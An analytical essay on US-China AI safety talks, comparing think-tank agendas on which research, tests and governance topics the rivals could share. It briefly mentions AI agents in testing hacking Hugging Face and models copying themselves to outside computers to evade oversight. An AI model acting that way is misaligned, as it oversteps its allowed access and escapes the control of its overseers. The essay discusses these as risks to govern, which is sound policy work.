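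The three technical methods are on the list because research on them seems to do little to make AI more capable. Multi-agent safety is about keeping AI systems safe when they interact with each other. Trading programs caused trouble of this kind in the "flash crash" of 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Guest and Williams reason that this research improves how systems interact but does little to make any single system more capable. The topic also suits cooperation, because the interacting systems may belong to owners in different countries.

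Power aversion methods are meant to stop an AI system from acquiring money or influence that nobody told it to acquire. They might make the system worse at some tasks, so a rival would gain little from learning them. Anomaly detection is meant to flag when a system behaves oddly or receives an input very unlike its training data. It warns of problems without making the system more capable, and false alarms can slow the system down.

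The case for discussing multi-agent safety has weakened most since 2024. A company that wants many AI agents to work on one job has a commercial use for methods that keep their interactions orderly. Guest and Williams expected many safety insights to contribute at least somewhat to proliferation, and they called for more research on when sharing them is worth the risk.

They raise a different problem with techniques against misuse, such as filters that block harmful requests. Chinese rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". With some changes, a filter that an American engineer designed to block questions about explosives could block questions about politics.

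RAND's list is shorter and contains no technical research. It suggests four subjects:

- frameworks for managing risk, such as those from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and from China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance;
- if-then commitments, in which a developer promises particular safeguards if its models reach a particular level of ability;
- red lines;
- lessons from setting up and running an AI safety institute.

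Talks on these subjects could still make Chinese AI easier to deploy, but they would avoid leaking the most sensitive technical details. The Americans might also learn about incident reporting. When RAND published the commentary, all three of China's AI regulations required it in some form, while the United States was still debating it.

RAND supports this choice by claiming that the US "quite clearly leads" on technical safety. This was probably true of the leading companies in January 2025, but it is now harder to judge. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap*, a newsletter summary of Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, reports that China published 812 papers on responsible AI in 2025 and the United States 394, a sharp reversal from the year before. Paper counts are a weak measure of quality, and "responsible AI" is a broad label. Still, if Chinese researchers are now doing a lot of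 this work, American experts could learn something from technical exchanges too.

Bucknall and colleagues examined four areas of technical work and judged how serious each of their four risks was in each area:

| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives opportunities for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
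| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification means checking an existing claim about an AI system or the resources behind it. An evaluator might try to find out what data a company used to train a model, whereas a verifier checks the company's statement that it used a particular dataset. The two sides can agree in advance what the check will reveal. Similarly, the Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Verification research also includes ways to measure how much computing power someone used and to identify AI-generated media.

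Verification still carries some risk. An inspector who visits a data centre to count chips will also see how its owners protect it, and a partner who helps design the verification system could add a way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in public and paying outsiders who find flaws.

Protocols are written procedures and standards, for example on what a company's safety framework should contain or what counts as an AI incident. The paper rates them best because they mostly record what everyone already knows. It even includes standards for protecting model weights, the files that hold a model's learned abilities, as long as no company reveals its own defences. The main danger is that governments and companies will use standards bodies to favour their own industries, as they have before.

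Infrastructure, such as shared software or a jointly owned computing cluster, received worse ratings because people can use it for almost anything. Evaluations received poor ratings mainly where the tests require specialist knowledge of weapons or hacking.

None of the 16 grades is higher than moderate. Bucknall and colleagues warn against concluding that rivals should avoid cooperating on infrastructure and evaluations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a later agenda from scientists in many countries, cites the paper in its list of areas for mutually beneficial cooperation, which includes certain risk evaluations, verification mechanisms and standards for managing risk.

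All three groups approve of talks on governance and standards, but they disagree about technical work. RAND would rather avoid it, while Guest and Williams would allow research that does little to make models more capable. Bucknall and colleagues favour verification, which needs a lot of engineering but mostly confirms what one side has already stated.

### A worked example: tests for biological-weapon knowledge

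Suppose an American laboratory has a test of whether a model knows enough virology to help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The groups would not treat all parts of the test the same way. RAND does not discuss biological tests, so its entries here are inferred from its writing on cyber tests and its general preference for non-technical subjects.

| Part of the test | Guest and Williams | RAND | Bucknall and colleagues |
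|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on who runs it, when, and who checks the result | Discuss | Discuss | Discuss |
| The result that should cause alarm | Discuss as a red line | Discuss as a red line | Discuss as a shared threshold |
| General software for running tests | No verdict | Safer to avoid | Probably safe to share |
| Ways to draw out the model's best performance | Withhold | Safer to avoid | Sensitive |
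| The questions and answers | Withhold | Safer to avoid | Sensitive, but a secure system might hide them |

Each group worries about a different leak. Guest and Williams point out that testers often reword requests or give a model extra training to make it more likely to show a dangerous ability, so anyone who learns to run the test well also learns to bring out the ability. They add that a country may prefer that its rivals struggle to measure their own offensive capabilities, because this makes it harder for the rivals to plan around those capabilities.

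RAND's concern about cyber tests would apply to the score, because a developer who can measure a skill can train for it. Bucknall and colleagues worry most about revealing the specialist knowledge in the questions. They cite early work on secure systems that could let one side test a model without showing the other side the test data. Such systems would protect the questions but do less about RAND's concern, since a developer who could run the test many times could still use the scores to guide training.

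The groups differ more on a test of whether a model can evade human oversight, for instance by copying itself to a computer its developer doesn't control. Guest and Williams would let experts share technical details of such a test, because they find it hard to imagine how a rival could use that ability directly against another country, and because everyone benefits if fewer developers release a model that can escape. RAND's advice to avoid technical matters would apply here as much as to the virology test. Bucknall and colleagues sort evaluations by whether the field is sensitive, so their answer would depend on how much hacking knowledge the test contains.

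Guest and Williams are probably right about the direction of the difference but too confident about its size. A model that copies itself to an outside computer and hides there needs many of the same skills as a hacker. Guest and Williams acknowledge part of this problem, noting that methods for testing whether an AI system can replicate itself could help people build better agents.

They also allow one exception for biological tests. Sharing the tests might be better for national security if a rival seems likely enough to cause an AI accident and unlikely enough to use weapons. They don't work out when this would apply, which would depend on intelligence that people at an unofficial dialogue don't have.

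Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and test, so a Chinese expert could now discuss those models' test results without revealing much that Washington couldn't measure itself. For example, CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6 per cent on a virology test, against a human average of 22.6 per cent. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards block fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the US models it used for comparison. The leading American companies mostly keep their model weights private, so American participants have more to lose by disclosing results.

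### Does the size of the American lead matter?

RAND's argument depends most on the gap between the two countries, because RAND assumes that technical knowledge would flow mainly from the United States to China. For Bucknall and colleagues, the gap is central to only one of four risks, that of helping a rival catch up. Neither of the dangers Guest and Williams describe requires an American lead, since a country can regret revealing its abilities whether it is ahead or behind. But when they discuss keeping dangerous AI from third countries, they assume that the United States and China are both well ahead of everyone else.

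RAND argues that withholding an insight from China could matter even if it only delays Chinese researchers, because a lead of "even just months" could be an important advantage, especially if progress at the leading laboratories becomes much faster. It accepts that there is some truth in the objection that China has many excellent AI researchers, who will probably discover most of what American researchers know sooner or later.

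Most recent estimates put the American lead at several months. The research organisation Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that in spring 2026 CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier, although DeepSeek's own report gave more favourable results. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, published in late November, cites a September estimate of three to six months for open-weight models and suggests that tighter chip rules and better protection of American models could widen the gap to nine months.

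Other estimates suggest the lead is tiny. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index found the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported that in October Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3 per cent on LiveBench, a set of tests on which DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4.

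These percentages are less informative than they look. The Stanford figure compares ratings of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, where people vote on which of two anonymous answers they prefer. The 39-point gap is small, since on the usual scale for such ratings the higher-rated model would win about 56 per cent of the votes. But a model could win nearly half of these votes while being much worse at difficult technical work.

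Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). CAISI estimated Kimi K3's cyber ability from a single set of 41 tasks and reported an unusually wide margin of error. Cyber is one of the fields where the screens are strictest, and such an uncertain estimate would not settle which side has more to lose from discussing it.

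*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, distinguishes a backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, from a forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position. Most published figures are backward-looking, so even a precise estimate would not quite answer RAND's question. RAND's reply depends on the forward-looking gap, because it matters how soon Chinese researchers would find a particular insight on their own. For one idea in interpretability, that might take a few weeks, or they might already have it.

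Most of the 2026 estimates of the gap are in months, so RAND's reply still holds, but they don't show how much any single topic would give away. If the smallest estimates are right, the danger of helping a rival catch up mostly disappears, and American experts have about as much to gain from technical talks as Chinese experts do. The other three risks that Bucknall and colleagues describe would remain. A backdoor is just as harmful when the two sides are equally capable, and a close race might make each side more eager to know exactly how good the other's unreleased models are.

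Dialogue is also probably a minor way for knowledge to pass between the two countries. Bucknall and colleagues note that China has been American researchers' largest foreign collaborator on AI safety papers since 2017. On 8 September 2026, according to The Korea Times, the FBI and two other US agencies said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Several leading Chinese laboratories dispute that their progress came from this. If the agencies are right, Chinese companies have been learning far more from American products than they could from an unofficial dialogue.

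The size of the US lead may have little effect on decisions in Washington. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be before it could comfortably slow down. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer, and that current policies seem to assume a larger lead is always better. Officials who think this way will be reluctant to approve technical talks whether the estimated lead is three months or nine. Talks on risk frameworks and red lines are easier to defend to them, because the value of those talks depends much less on who is ahead.

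## What do RAND, Carnegie, Brookings and others put first, and what do they leave out?

Even officials who believe the American lead can never be too large may agree to discuss dangers to both countries. Several groups, most of them in Washington, have written agendas for such talks, mainly in 2026, when Trump and Xi revived the official dialogue. The groups largely agree on where to begin, but disagree about whether the two governments should promise each other anything and how urgently they need to discuss AI systems that escape human control.

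### Why terrorists and criminals come first

The earliest agendas had other priorities. In January 2024, four months before the Geneva meeting, Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* recommended discussing military uses of AI, data sharing, and standards for labelling AI-generated media. On military uses, Brookings wanted both countries to expect rigorous testing before anyone deployed an AI-enabled system, and to agree that only humans may decide to launch nuclear weapons.

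On data, Brookings had in mind projects such as disease research, where scientists could learn more from pooled records but either government might block the exchange for fear of handing over human genomes. Experts from both countries could develop standards for privacy-enhancing technologies, which can let a developer train a model on data without seeing the personal details in it.

By May 2026, misuse by non-state actors had become the leading concern. After the Beijing summit, Bessent said the talks would look for best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", Semafor reported. One reason was Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company would not release the model publicly. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for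 Brookings in July, call this the turning point for efforts to restart the talks.

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a Carnegie commentary published the day before the summit, Singer (2026) expected Chinese models to have similar abilities soon. Washington could then no longer assume that the most dangerous hacking tools would be American.

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at Brookings, explained the case for starting with threats from non-state actors in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, a written interview with his colleague Ryan Hass. Terrorists and criminals could attack either country, so both governments want to stop them. The two governments can cooperate on this without broad trust and without giving up anything in their competition with each other. The subject is also easier for diplomats to discuss because neither delegation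 has to accuse the other or accept limits on its armed forces.

Chan also gives a reason why neither country can deal with the problem alone, which he calls "safety arbitrage". A criminal whose request an American model refuses can try a Chinese one, and the reverse, so each country's protection depends partly on the other's safeguards. He proposes three remedies:

- The two governments would agree on nonbinding guidelines for releasing advanced models, with guardrails against cyber, chemical and biological misuse and shared definitions of high-risk uses.
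- They would share limited information about attempted misuse, such as prompts, patterns of behaviour, suspected aims and the kinds of people involved.
- They would set up emergency channels for AI-related incidents.

The second proposal could help companies directly. If an American developer reported that a group was splitting a question about a pathogen into many harmless-looking ones, a Chinese developer could look for the same pattern. Developers would have to describe the method without teaching it to others, and would probably want to remove details that identified innocent users.

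The focus on non-state actors leaves out state hackers, who are some of the most capable attackers. According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, government threat-intelligence teams have already documented hostile states using advanced models to automate cyberattacks. Washington and Beijing probably each worry more about the other's hackers than about criminals. Governments also sometimes hire private hackers, so the two sides could disagree about whether a particular group counts as non-state.

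Action by the United States and China alone may also not be enough. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays, members of the Brookings–Tsinghua delegations consider what conditions would make coordination feasible and whether other countries would need help building their own defences. On biological weapons, for example, Singer notes that better physical security at biological laboratories would have to be global, because a terrorist who has learned from a model how to handle a pathogen would still need to obtain one, and could try to do so in any country.

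### What each country would do alone, and what it would share

Singer wanted the two governments to begin by discussing how to test models for extreme risks. He compared this to crash-testing cars, except that a model can change after release as developers update it and users discover new abilities. He thought the two sides could discuss how to organise red teams, but should not share the prompts they use to draw out sensitive data or the specialist knowledge that goes into models in fields such as biology. He also wanted US officials to consult the companies beforehand, so that nobody gives away secrets by accident, while remembering that companies have their own interests.

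He thinks this conversation was impossible in 2024 because only the Americans wanted it. Since then, Shanghai AI Lab, a leading Chinese research institute, has developed its own tests for extreme risks. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the lab's results were similar to Anthropic's.

Matt Sheehan, Singer's colleague at Carnegie, described how such an exchange could work without an agreement. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks of its own AI because it believed this was essential to its own security, whatever the other did. The division would look roughly like this:

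| Matter | What each country decides alone | What it could share |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Which models to test, and what to do about a bad result | Ways to test whether a model can find new pathogens or evade its operator's control |
| Safeguards | Which protections to build or require | Techniques that make models much safer and hardly more capable |
| Rules for companies | Its own laws and how strictly to enforce them | How the rules work, and what regulators have learned from them |
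| New threats | How to respond | Warnings, and methods of detecting the threat |

Officials would handle the sensitive items in their own dialogue, and Track II meetings could cover the rest. If technical detail seemed too risky, the experts could discuss broader approaches to testing instead. Sheehan's rule of thumb for the second row is that Americans should want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. This principle is easier to understand than to apply, because nobody has a unit for safety that would produce such numbers. It also conflicts with RAND's argument that safer AI could itself make China a stronger competitor.

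Sheehan expects the United States and China to learn from each other. American companies and universities have done more research on the safety of advanced AI, while Chinese regulators have more practice at regulating it. Over about four years, those regulators have built a system of mandatory registration and testing, with technical standards written by people from industry, universities and government. Sheehan thinks the United States could borrow parts of this system but should not copy it outright, because much of it conflicts with American ideas about free speech and state power over companies.

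Sheehan argues that talks are useful even if both countries only do what they would have done anyway, because talks help each country do it better and replace guesses with information. A government that knows nothing about its rival's safeguards will assume there are none, and may then cut its own precautions to keep up.

He doesn't ask the Americans to trust what they hear. If Chinese officials say they take a risk "very seriously", the Americans can ask how they test for it, and people who have done the work will usually give better answers than people who haven't. The Americans would learn how well the Chinese understand the risk, but not whether they will act on it.

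MacCarthy and Schonander propose a stricter version of Sheehan's approach. They say neither side should make its tests or safeguards conditional on the other adopting the same ones, and the two should not aim for a treaty "or even shared norms". Government experts would meet regularly, explain how they assess and reduce a short list of risks, and keep each other up to date. Their model for any understanding that emerges is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Each government already wanted humans to control the decision to use those weapons, so they only had to negotiate when and how to say so.

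Other experts want more. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, proposes agreements that would place some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo suggests a crisis mechanism with red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity and other dangers. MacCarthy and Schonander think both proposals are too ambitious for now, but they accept that red lines might follow once the two sides have built some confidence. Their position is also hard to reconcile with Chan's common guidelines, because nonbinding guidelines that both countries follow are more or less shared norms.

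### When acting alone is not enough

A made-up example shows which precautions a country would take without an agreement. Suppose a country that rushes ahead while its rival takes care gains a lead worth 10 points, and the rival loses 10. If both rush, neither gains a lead. Rushing is then worth 10 points to each country whatever the other does. But each country that rushes also raises the chance of a disaster in which each would lose 100 points.

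If rushing adds 15 percentage points to that chance, the country that rushes loses 15 points on average and gains only 10, so it should take care whatever its rival does. If rushing adds only 5 points, it loses 5 and gains 10, so both countries rush. The total risk is then 10 per cent, neither has a lead, and each is 10 points worse off than if both had taken care.

Safety in parallel works well when a country benefits from a safety measure whatever its rival does. When a country loses by acting alone, the two need an agreement, and probably some way to check each other's compliance. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus and accepts that his approach may prove insufficient. Testing a model before release is probably like the first case, since a developer gains from knowing what its product can do. Slowing the development of the most advanced models looks more like the second, because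 the country that slows down loses ground if its rival doesn't.

RAND researchers reached a related conclusion using a more formal model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They found that incentives will keep favouring speed until someone designs ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks. Common knowledge means that each government knows the risks, knows that the other knows them, and knows that the other knows this too.

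*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), also from RAND, adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse or alignment failures, which could create conditions for cooperation. In the example, talks might help most by giving both countries good evidence about whether the added risk is 5 points or 15.

### Where loss of control stands

RAND's other work on cooperation starts from AGI too, and takes loss of control more seriously than the agendas built around non-state actors. Its researchers group the dangers of AGI into what Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, calls five hard problems:

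- One country could suddenly acquire a decisive new weapon.
- AI could shift the balance of power between countries, for example by transforming their economies.
- People without expertise could become able to make weapons of mass destruction.
- AI systems could begin to act as independent agents.
- The race itself could make the world less stable, as each government fears what the other is about to achieve.

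In an August 2025 RAND paper, Michael Chase and William Marcellino consider the incentives for the United States and China across these problems and conclude that at least some cooperation is likely to leave both countries better placed to avoid bad outcomes. They don't expect it to happen by itself, and call for "a deliberate and carefully calibrated diplomatic effort" that starts now, partly to reduce the risk of a war that neither country wants.

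The incentives probably differ a great deal across the five problems. Neither government gains if amateurs can make a plague or if AI systems stop obeying people. But each would like to be the first to have a decisive weapon, and the best they can do on that problem may be to avoid panicking about each other's progress.

RAND returned to the subject in May 2026 with *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security*, which proposes five lines of effort for preserving "strategic optionality", meaning that Washington should keep the option of working with China later even if it doesn't want to now. This aim is cautious but sensible, because the government might change its mind quickly after an accident. Unprepared officials would then have to find counterparts and agree on a subject in the middle of a crisis.

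In August 2026, CNAS (2026) divided the development of AGI into four phases: both countries are pursuing it, one is about to reach it, one has it, and both have it. The choices facing the two governments change with each phase. CNAS adds that the phases may blur together if nobody can tell exactly when AGI arrives. This would complicate any plan to postpone the hardest subjects until the danger is closer, because the governments might not know when to start discussing them.

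Loss of control is much less prominent in the agendas for official talks. MacCarthy and Schonander leave it off their initial list of risks, although they would discuss alignment and ways to keep models inside safe environments. Asia Society expects it to reach the agenda only in its most optimistic scenario. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy counts it among four concerns that both countries share, along with cyber escalation, help with biological or chemical weapons, and large-scale manipulation, but calls it the most debated and hardest to define. A government can describe a terrorist attack precisely, but it is harder to say when an AI agent that ignores an instruction has escaped control.

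Unofficial experts have been keener to discuss loss of control. An essay in Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* lists it among the subjects of recent Track II meetings, along with AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological risks. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*, three American experts describe a trip to China on which they all focused on loss of control. One drew on Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint, and another explained how several layers of monitoring could help people govern an AI system from within.

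The most detailed proposal that experts from both countries have endorsed is older. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of a meeting in Beijing that October with the China-U.S. Green Fund. Its participants recommended:

- a high-level dialogue on loss of control between leading AI laboratories and safety experts, protected from the pressures of the wider relationship;
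- bilateral talks on AI safety and security that focus on interoperable testing, so that each country can make sense of the other's results without using identical tests;
- a norm that neither country carries out cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure;
- joint work on AI safety red lines, under the United Nations and elsewhere, with countries such as Britain, Canada and Singapore taking part in discussions of extreme risks;
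- joint research on AI in less sensitive fields, in which they include healthcare, green technology and biotechnology.

The last item looks odd beside the other agendas, which treat biology as one of the most sensitive fields. The participants may have been thinking of medicines, but a model that helps to design a drug may also provide a good deal of information about toxins. The proposed laboratory dialogue would be difficult in practice, because Chinese companies are unlikely to join without their government's approval, and American companies negotiating with Washington over model releases would be cautious about what they told Chinese rivals.

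### Could the two countries agree to slow down?

The most ambitious agenda is *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (September 2026), published shortly before the New York talks by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank close to the Democratic Party. "Pacing the frontier" means moderating how fast companies develop the most advanced AI, so that methods of controlling it can keep up. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter urging the US government to support international efforts to do this, though they did not say how it would work.

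That summer, AI models had broken into other organisations' systems. In the best-known case, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The Center for American Progress wanted the American delegation to open with a technical briefing on the incident and let the Chinese ask questions. It quotes Helen Toner, head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, who argues that honestly showing what American experts have observed is a powerful way to influence China.

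The think tank then recommends five results to aim for:

1. an emergency line for urgent AI safety concerns;
2. a definition of a "genuine security threat" from advanced AI that would lead to steps to pace development;
3. a regular working group on pacing, with officials, scientists, companies and safety groups, and a date for its next meeting;
4. a joint declaration that the latest research on alignment and control is best shared publicly;
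5. a joint statement by Trump and Xi about misalignment and loss of control.

The phrase in the second item comes from China. In a post that many observers read as Beijing's conditions for the talks, the state broadcaster CCTV asked both sides to separate genuine security threats from mere technological competition. The Center for American Progress treats this as an opening and recommends starting with a narrow definition that the governments could widen later.

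The two governments would find it difficult to agree on even a narrow definition. Washington regards a model that finds software flaws as a security threat and restricts who may use it. Chinese officials could reasonably see this restriction as an attempt to keep a useful product from their companies. But they might agree on an extreme case, such as a model that copies itself onto outside computers and resists removal, because neither government would gain a commercial advantage from it.

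The CCTV post also asked the United States to prove first that its rules bind its own companies. The Center for American Progress thinks Washington has mostly met this condition. Federal officials have held back releases by Anthropic and OpenAI. A secret "voluntary framework" for vetting advanced models exempts Chinese open-weight models, so Chinese models face fewer restrictions in the United States than American ones do. Starting in January 2028, Illinois will also require independent audits of the most advanced models.

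The fourth proposal, from the Center for American Progress, contradicts RAND's caution most directly. The Center would publish alignment and control research even if China published nothing, in the hope that Chinese developers would build the methods into the models they release. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives much the same reason for spreading alignment methods. The Center limits its recommendation to this research and remains wary of Chinese attempts to obtain other American technology.

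Bessent had already rejected a pause, saying on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This is the reasoning behind the second case in the numerical example, and a Chinese official could say the same about the Americans. The Center for American Progress hopes Chinese cooperation would change his calculation, but admits it might not.

The two governments later announced an incident channel and another round of talks, which cover the first proposal and a small part of the third. Their published accounts of the autumn meetings include no definition of a genuine threat, no commitment to publish research and no working group on pacing. Xi's remark in Shenzhen about keeping AI under human control came closest to the fifth proposal. In another Carnegie commentary, Jeffrey Prescott accuses Trump of throwing Xi a party instead of addressing AI safety, and argues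 that both governments and the industry chose ceremony over action.

### What the agendas keep off the table

| Agenda | Chips and export controls | Open-weight models | Also excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings, January 2024 | Excluded | Not discussed | Criticism of Chinese surveillance |
| Singer, May 2026 | No trade of chips for safety promises | Not discussed | Prompts that draw out sensitive data; specialist knowledge in fields such as biology |
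| MacCarthy and Schonander, July 2026 | A separate process | Discuss their security, but don't press China to restrict them | Access to US models; treaties |
| Sheehan, July 2026 | No bargaining | Not discussed | Binding agreements, for now |
| Center for American Progress, September 2026 | Must not take over the talks | No limits proposed | Sharing of other American technology |
| National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, October 2025 | Asks both countries to loosen controls | No limits proposed | Little |

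The American commentators reject easing chip export controls in exchange for Chinese cooperation on safety, for slightly different reasons. Brookings predicted in 2024 that the Biden administration would never agree to discuss export controls in this channel. Sheehan argues that safety work would be poor if China did it as a reluctant concession, and says the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials are interested only in chips. MacCarthy and Schonander add that Washington must not use safety talks to hold back Chinese models either.

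The National Committee's dialogue is the exception because it covers the whole digital economy. The Chinese delegation included the executive secretary of the China Semiconductor Industry Association. Participants recommended that both countries move from broad restrictions on advanced chips towards permits for uses that don't affect national security.

AI safety and export controls have become harder to keep apart since these commentators wrote. Kimmel, a former US diplomat who surveyed negotiators for ChinaTalk, advises leaving export controls to the economic channels where officials already discuss them. But the trade negotiators now run the AI dialogue too, so even if the two subjects had separate meetings, each side would know what the other wanted in both.

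Ruling out pressure on open-weight releases weakens an agenda meant to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and criminals, because these releases are one of the easiest ways for them to get it. Almost all of China's leading models are open. Anyone who downloads such a model can change it without the developer's knowledge, and the original safeguards may not survive.

MacCarthy and Schonander argue that Beijing would see such pressure as an attempt to restrain its companies, and that the Trump administration itself encourages open models. They suggest that experts work together on making open models safer, which is still an unsolved technical problem. Researchers may well find this easier to cooperate on than most subjects, since the models are public. But unless they solve the problem, Chan's guidelines could protect the public only if developers applied them before release and sometimes decided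 not to publish a model.

Access to American models raises a similar difficulty. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems before attackers had comparable tools. By July the group had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. Anthropic's chief executive had also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. The US government then restricted Mythos 5, a later version, to approved American users.

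MacCarthy and Schonander concede that access might help Chinese institutions defend themselves, but they consider granting it politically impossible in Washington. The two countries would therefore be discussing a common defence against hackers while the United States withheld its best defensive tool from China. The United States has good reason to withhold the tool, because it could also be used for attacks.

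Who attends also affects what gets discussed. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the complaints in Geneva on a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese foreign-policy officials, and want both kinds of people on each side. The National Committee participants would also include AI companies. Kimmel suggests that Washington request public comments before talks, as it did for the US–China Board of Trade, and ask experts specific questions, such as which safety efforts would fail without the other government.

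### The case against talking

Opposition to the dialogue does not follow party lines, according to Semafor. Some critics think it could backfire, and even supporters are wary of trusting China. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a defence think tank in Virginia, argues that China has consistently accepted the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to avoid enforcement. American courts would hold American companies to any new AI rules, so the rules would probably restrict the United States more than China.

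Kimmel describes a similar problem with cybersecurity. During Xi's 2015 visit to the United States, the two governments said they would not "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. The understanding did not last long, and neither country trusted the other to judge what counted as intent. The security firm FireEye reported in 2016 that Chinese intrusions had fallen, but the decline had begun more than a year before the pledge, so it is hard to know how much the pledge contributed.

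This objection is stronger against the ambitious agendas than the modest ones. Compliance with an agreement to slow AI development would be hard to check, and the country that complied would lose ground if the other cheated. An exchange about testing methods avoids this problem because it involves no promise that either country could break. But the modest agendas can't deliver the restraint that people who fear losing control of AI want most.

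Critics also say that Beijing will stall. Kimmel accepts that long negotiations tend to preserve the status quo, which is probably what Beijing wants in some areas. But he thinks either government might want talks that achieve nothing, so that it can announce something after a summit, look responsible or delay binding rules. If the two sides only exchange information, Washington loses little from delay as long as it doesn't postpone its own protective measures.

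Unrelated crises can also end talks. China suspended military, law enforcement and climate dialogues in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then US House Speaker, visited Taiwan. The National Committee participants therefore ask for contact points that can survive political change in both countries. Asia Society also blames weak institutions, and adds that the leadership of US agencies changes with each administration, so an endorsement by the two presidents may produce only "a channel rather than a process".

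Kimmel replies that the critics' complaints are mostly fair but cover only some of the possible subjects. The two governments will never agree about censorship, and Washington should respond with its own measures. But there are still dangers that both want to avoid, and McGuire shows that a person can support both tighter chip controls and safety talks.

The objection about language is harder to answer this way because it also applies to the shared dangers. When Xi called in July for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may have meant that it should be safe for its users, or that China should be able to rely on its own technology without fear of foreign interference. Kimmel warns that an agreement means little if the two countries define its terms differently. Participants in the National Committee's dialogue had the same difficulty with "safety", even though they were private experts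 who wanted to agree.

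## What has the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue achieved with its shared glossary?

Experts convened by Brookings and Tsinghua CISS have tried to address this difficulty by writing down what each side means by its terms. They produced two glossaries, one American and one Chinese, though people often call the result a shared glossary. Each institution publishes its own.

### Who takes part

The dialogue grew out of a session on AI that CISS held in July 2019 at Tsinghua's World Peace Forum in Beijing. Brookings then approached Fu Ying about regular talks. Xiao Qian, CISS's deputy director, gave this account in Brookings' webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). The teams first met in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS.

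Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks while at Brookings, worried about the growing talk of an AI arms race. He also thought nuclear nonproliferation norms had begun between two rivals before other countries adopted them, and that AI norms might do the same.

By the time of the webinar, Colin Kahl, formerly the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, was leading the American team. Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) lists 17 members of the Chinese team and mentions a few others "who prefer not to be identified". Most of the 17 are scholars of law or international relations, two are retired senior colonels, and only one runs a technical laboratory. The Chinese team is well suited to discussing definitions and military crises, but less so to discussing how to test a model.

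The Minderoo Foundation, one of the two funders, belongs to the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest and his family. CISS also does research for several Chinese ministries, including the Foreign Ministry. This work gives its scholars access to officials, but it probably gives them a reason to stay close to official positions.

### Two lists instead of one

In the early rounds, each team sent the other memos on how AI systems fail. Meserole thinks these were some of the most useful documents the dialogue produced. If either side believes the other's engineers don't understand the dangers, it can argue that its own caution is pointless. The memos made that argument harder to sustain.

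By April 2024, when CISS published its interim report, CISS had proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42, and the two had reached what CISS called a "joint interpretation" of 25. Xiao said the teams were encouraged by the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five recognised nuclear powers had taken about ten years to produce. So the Chinese side, at least, seems to have hoped for a single text.

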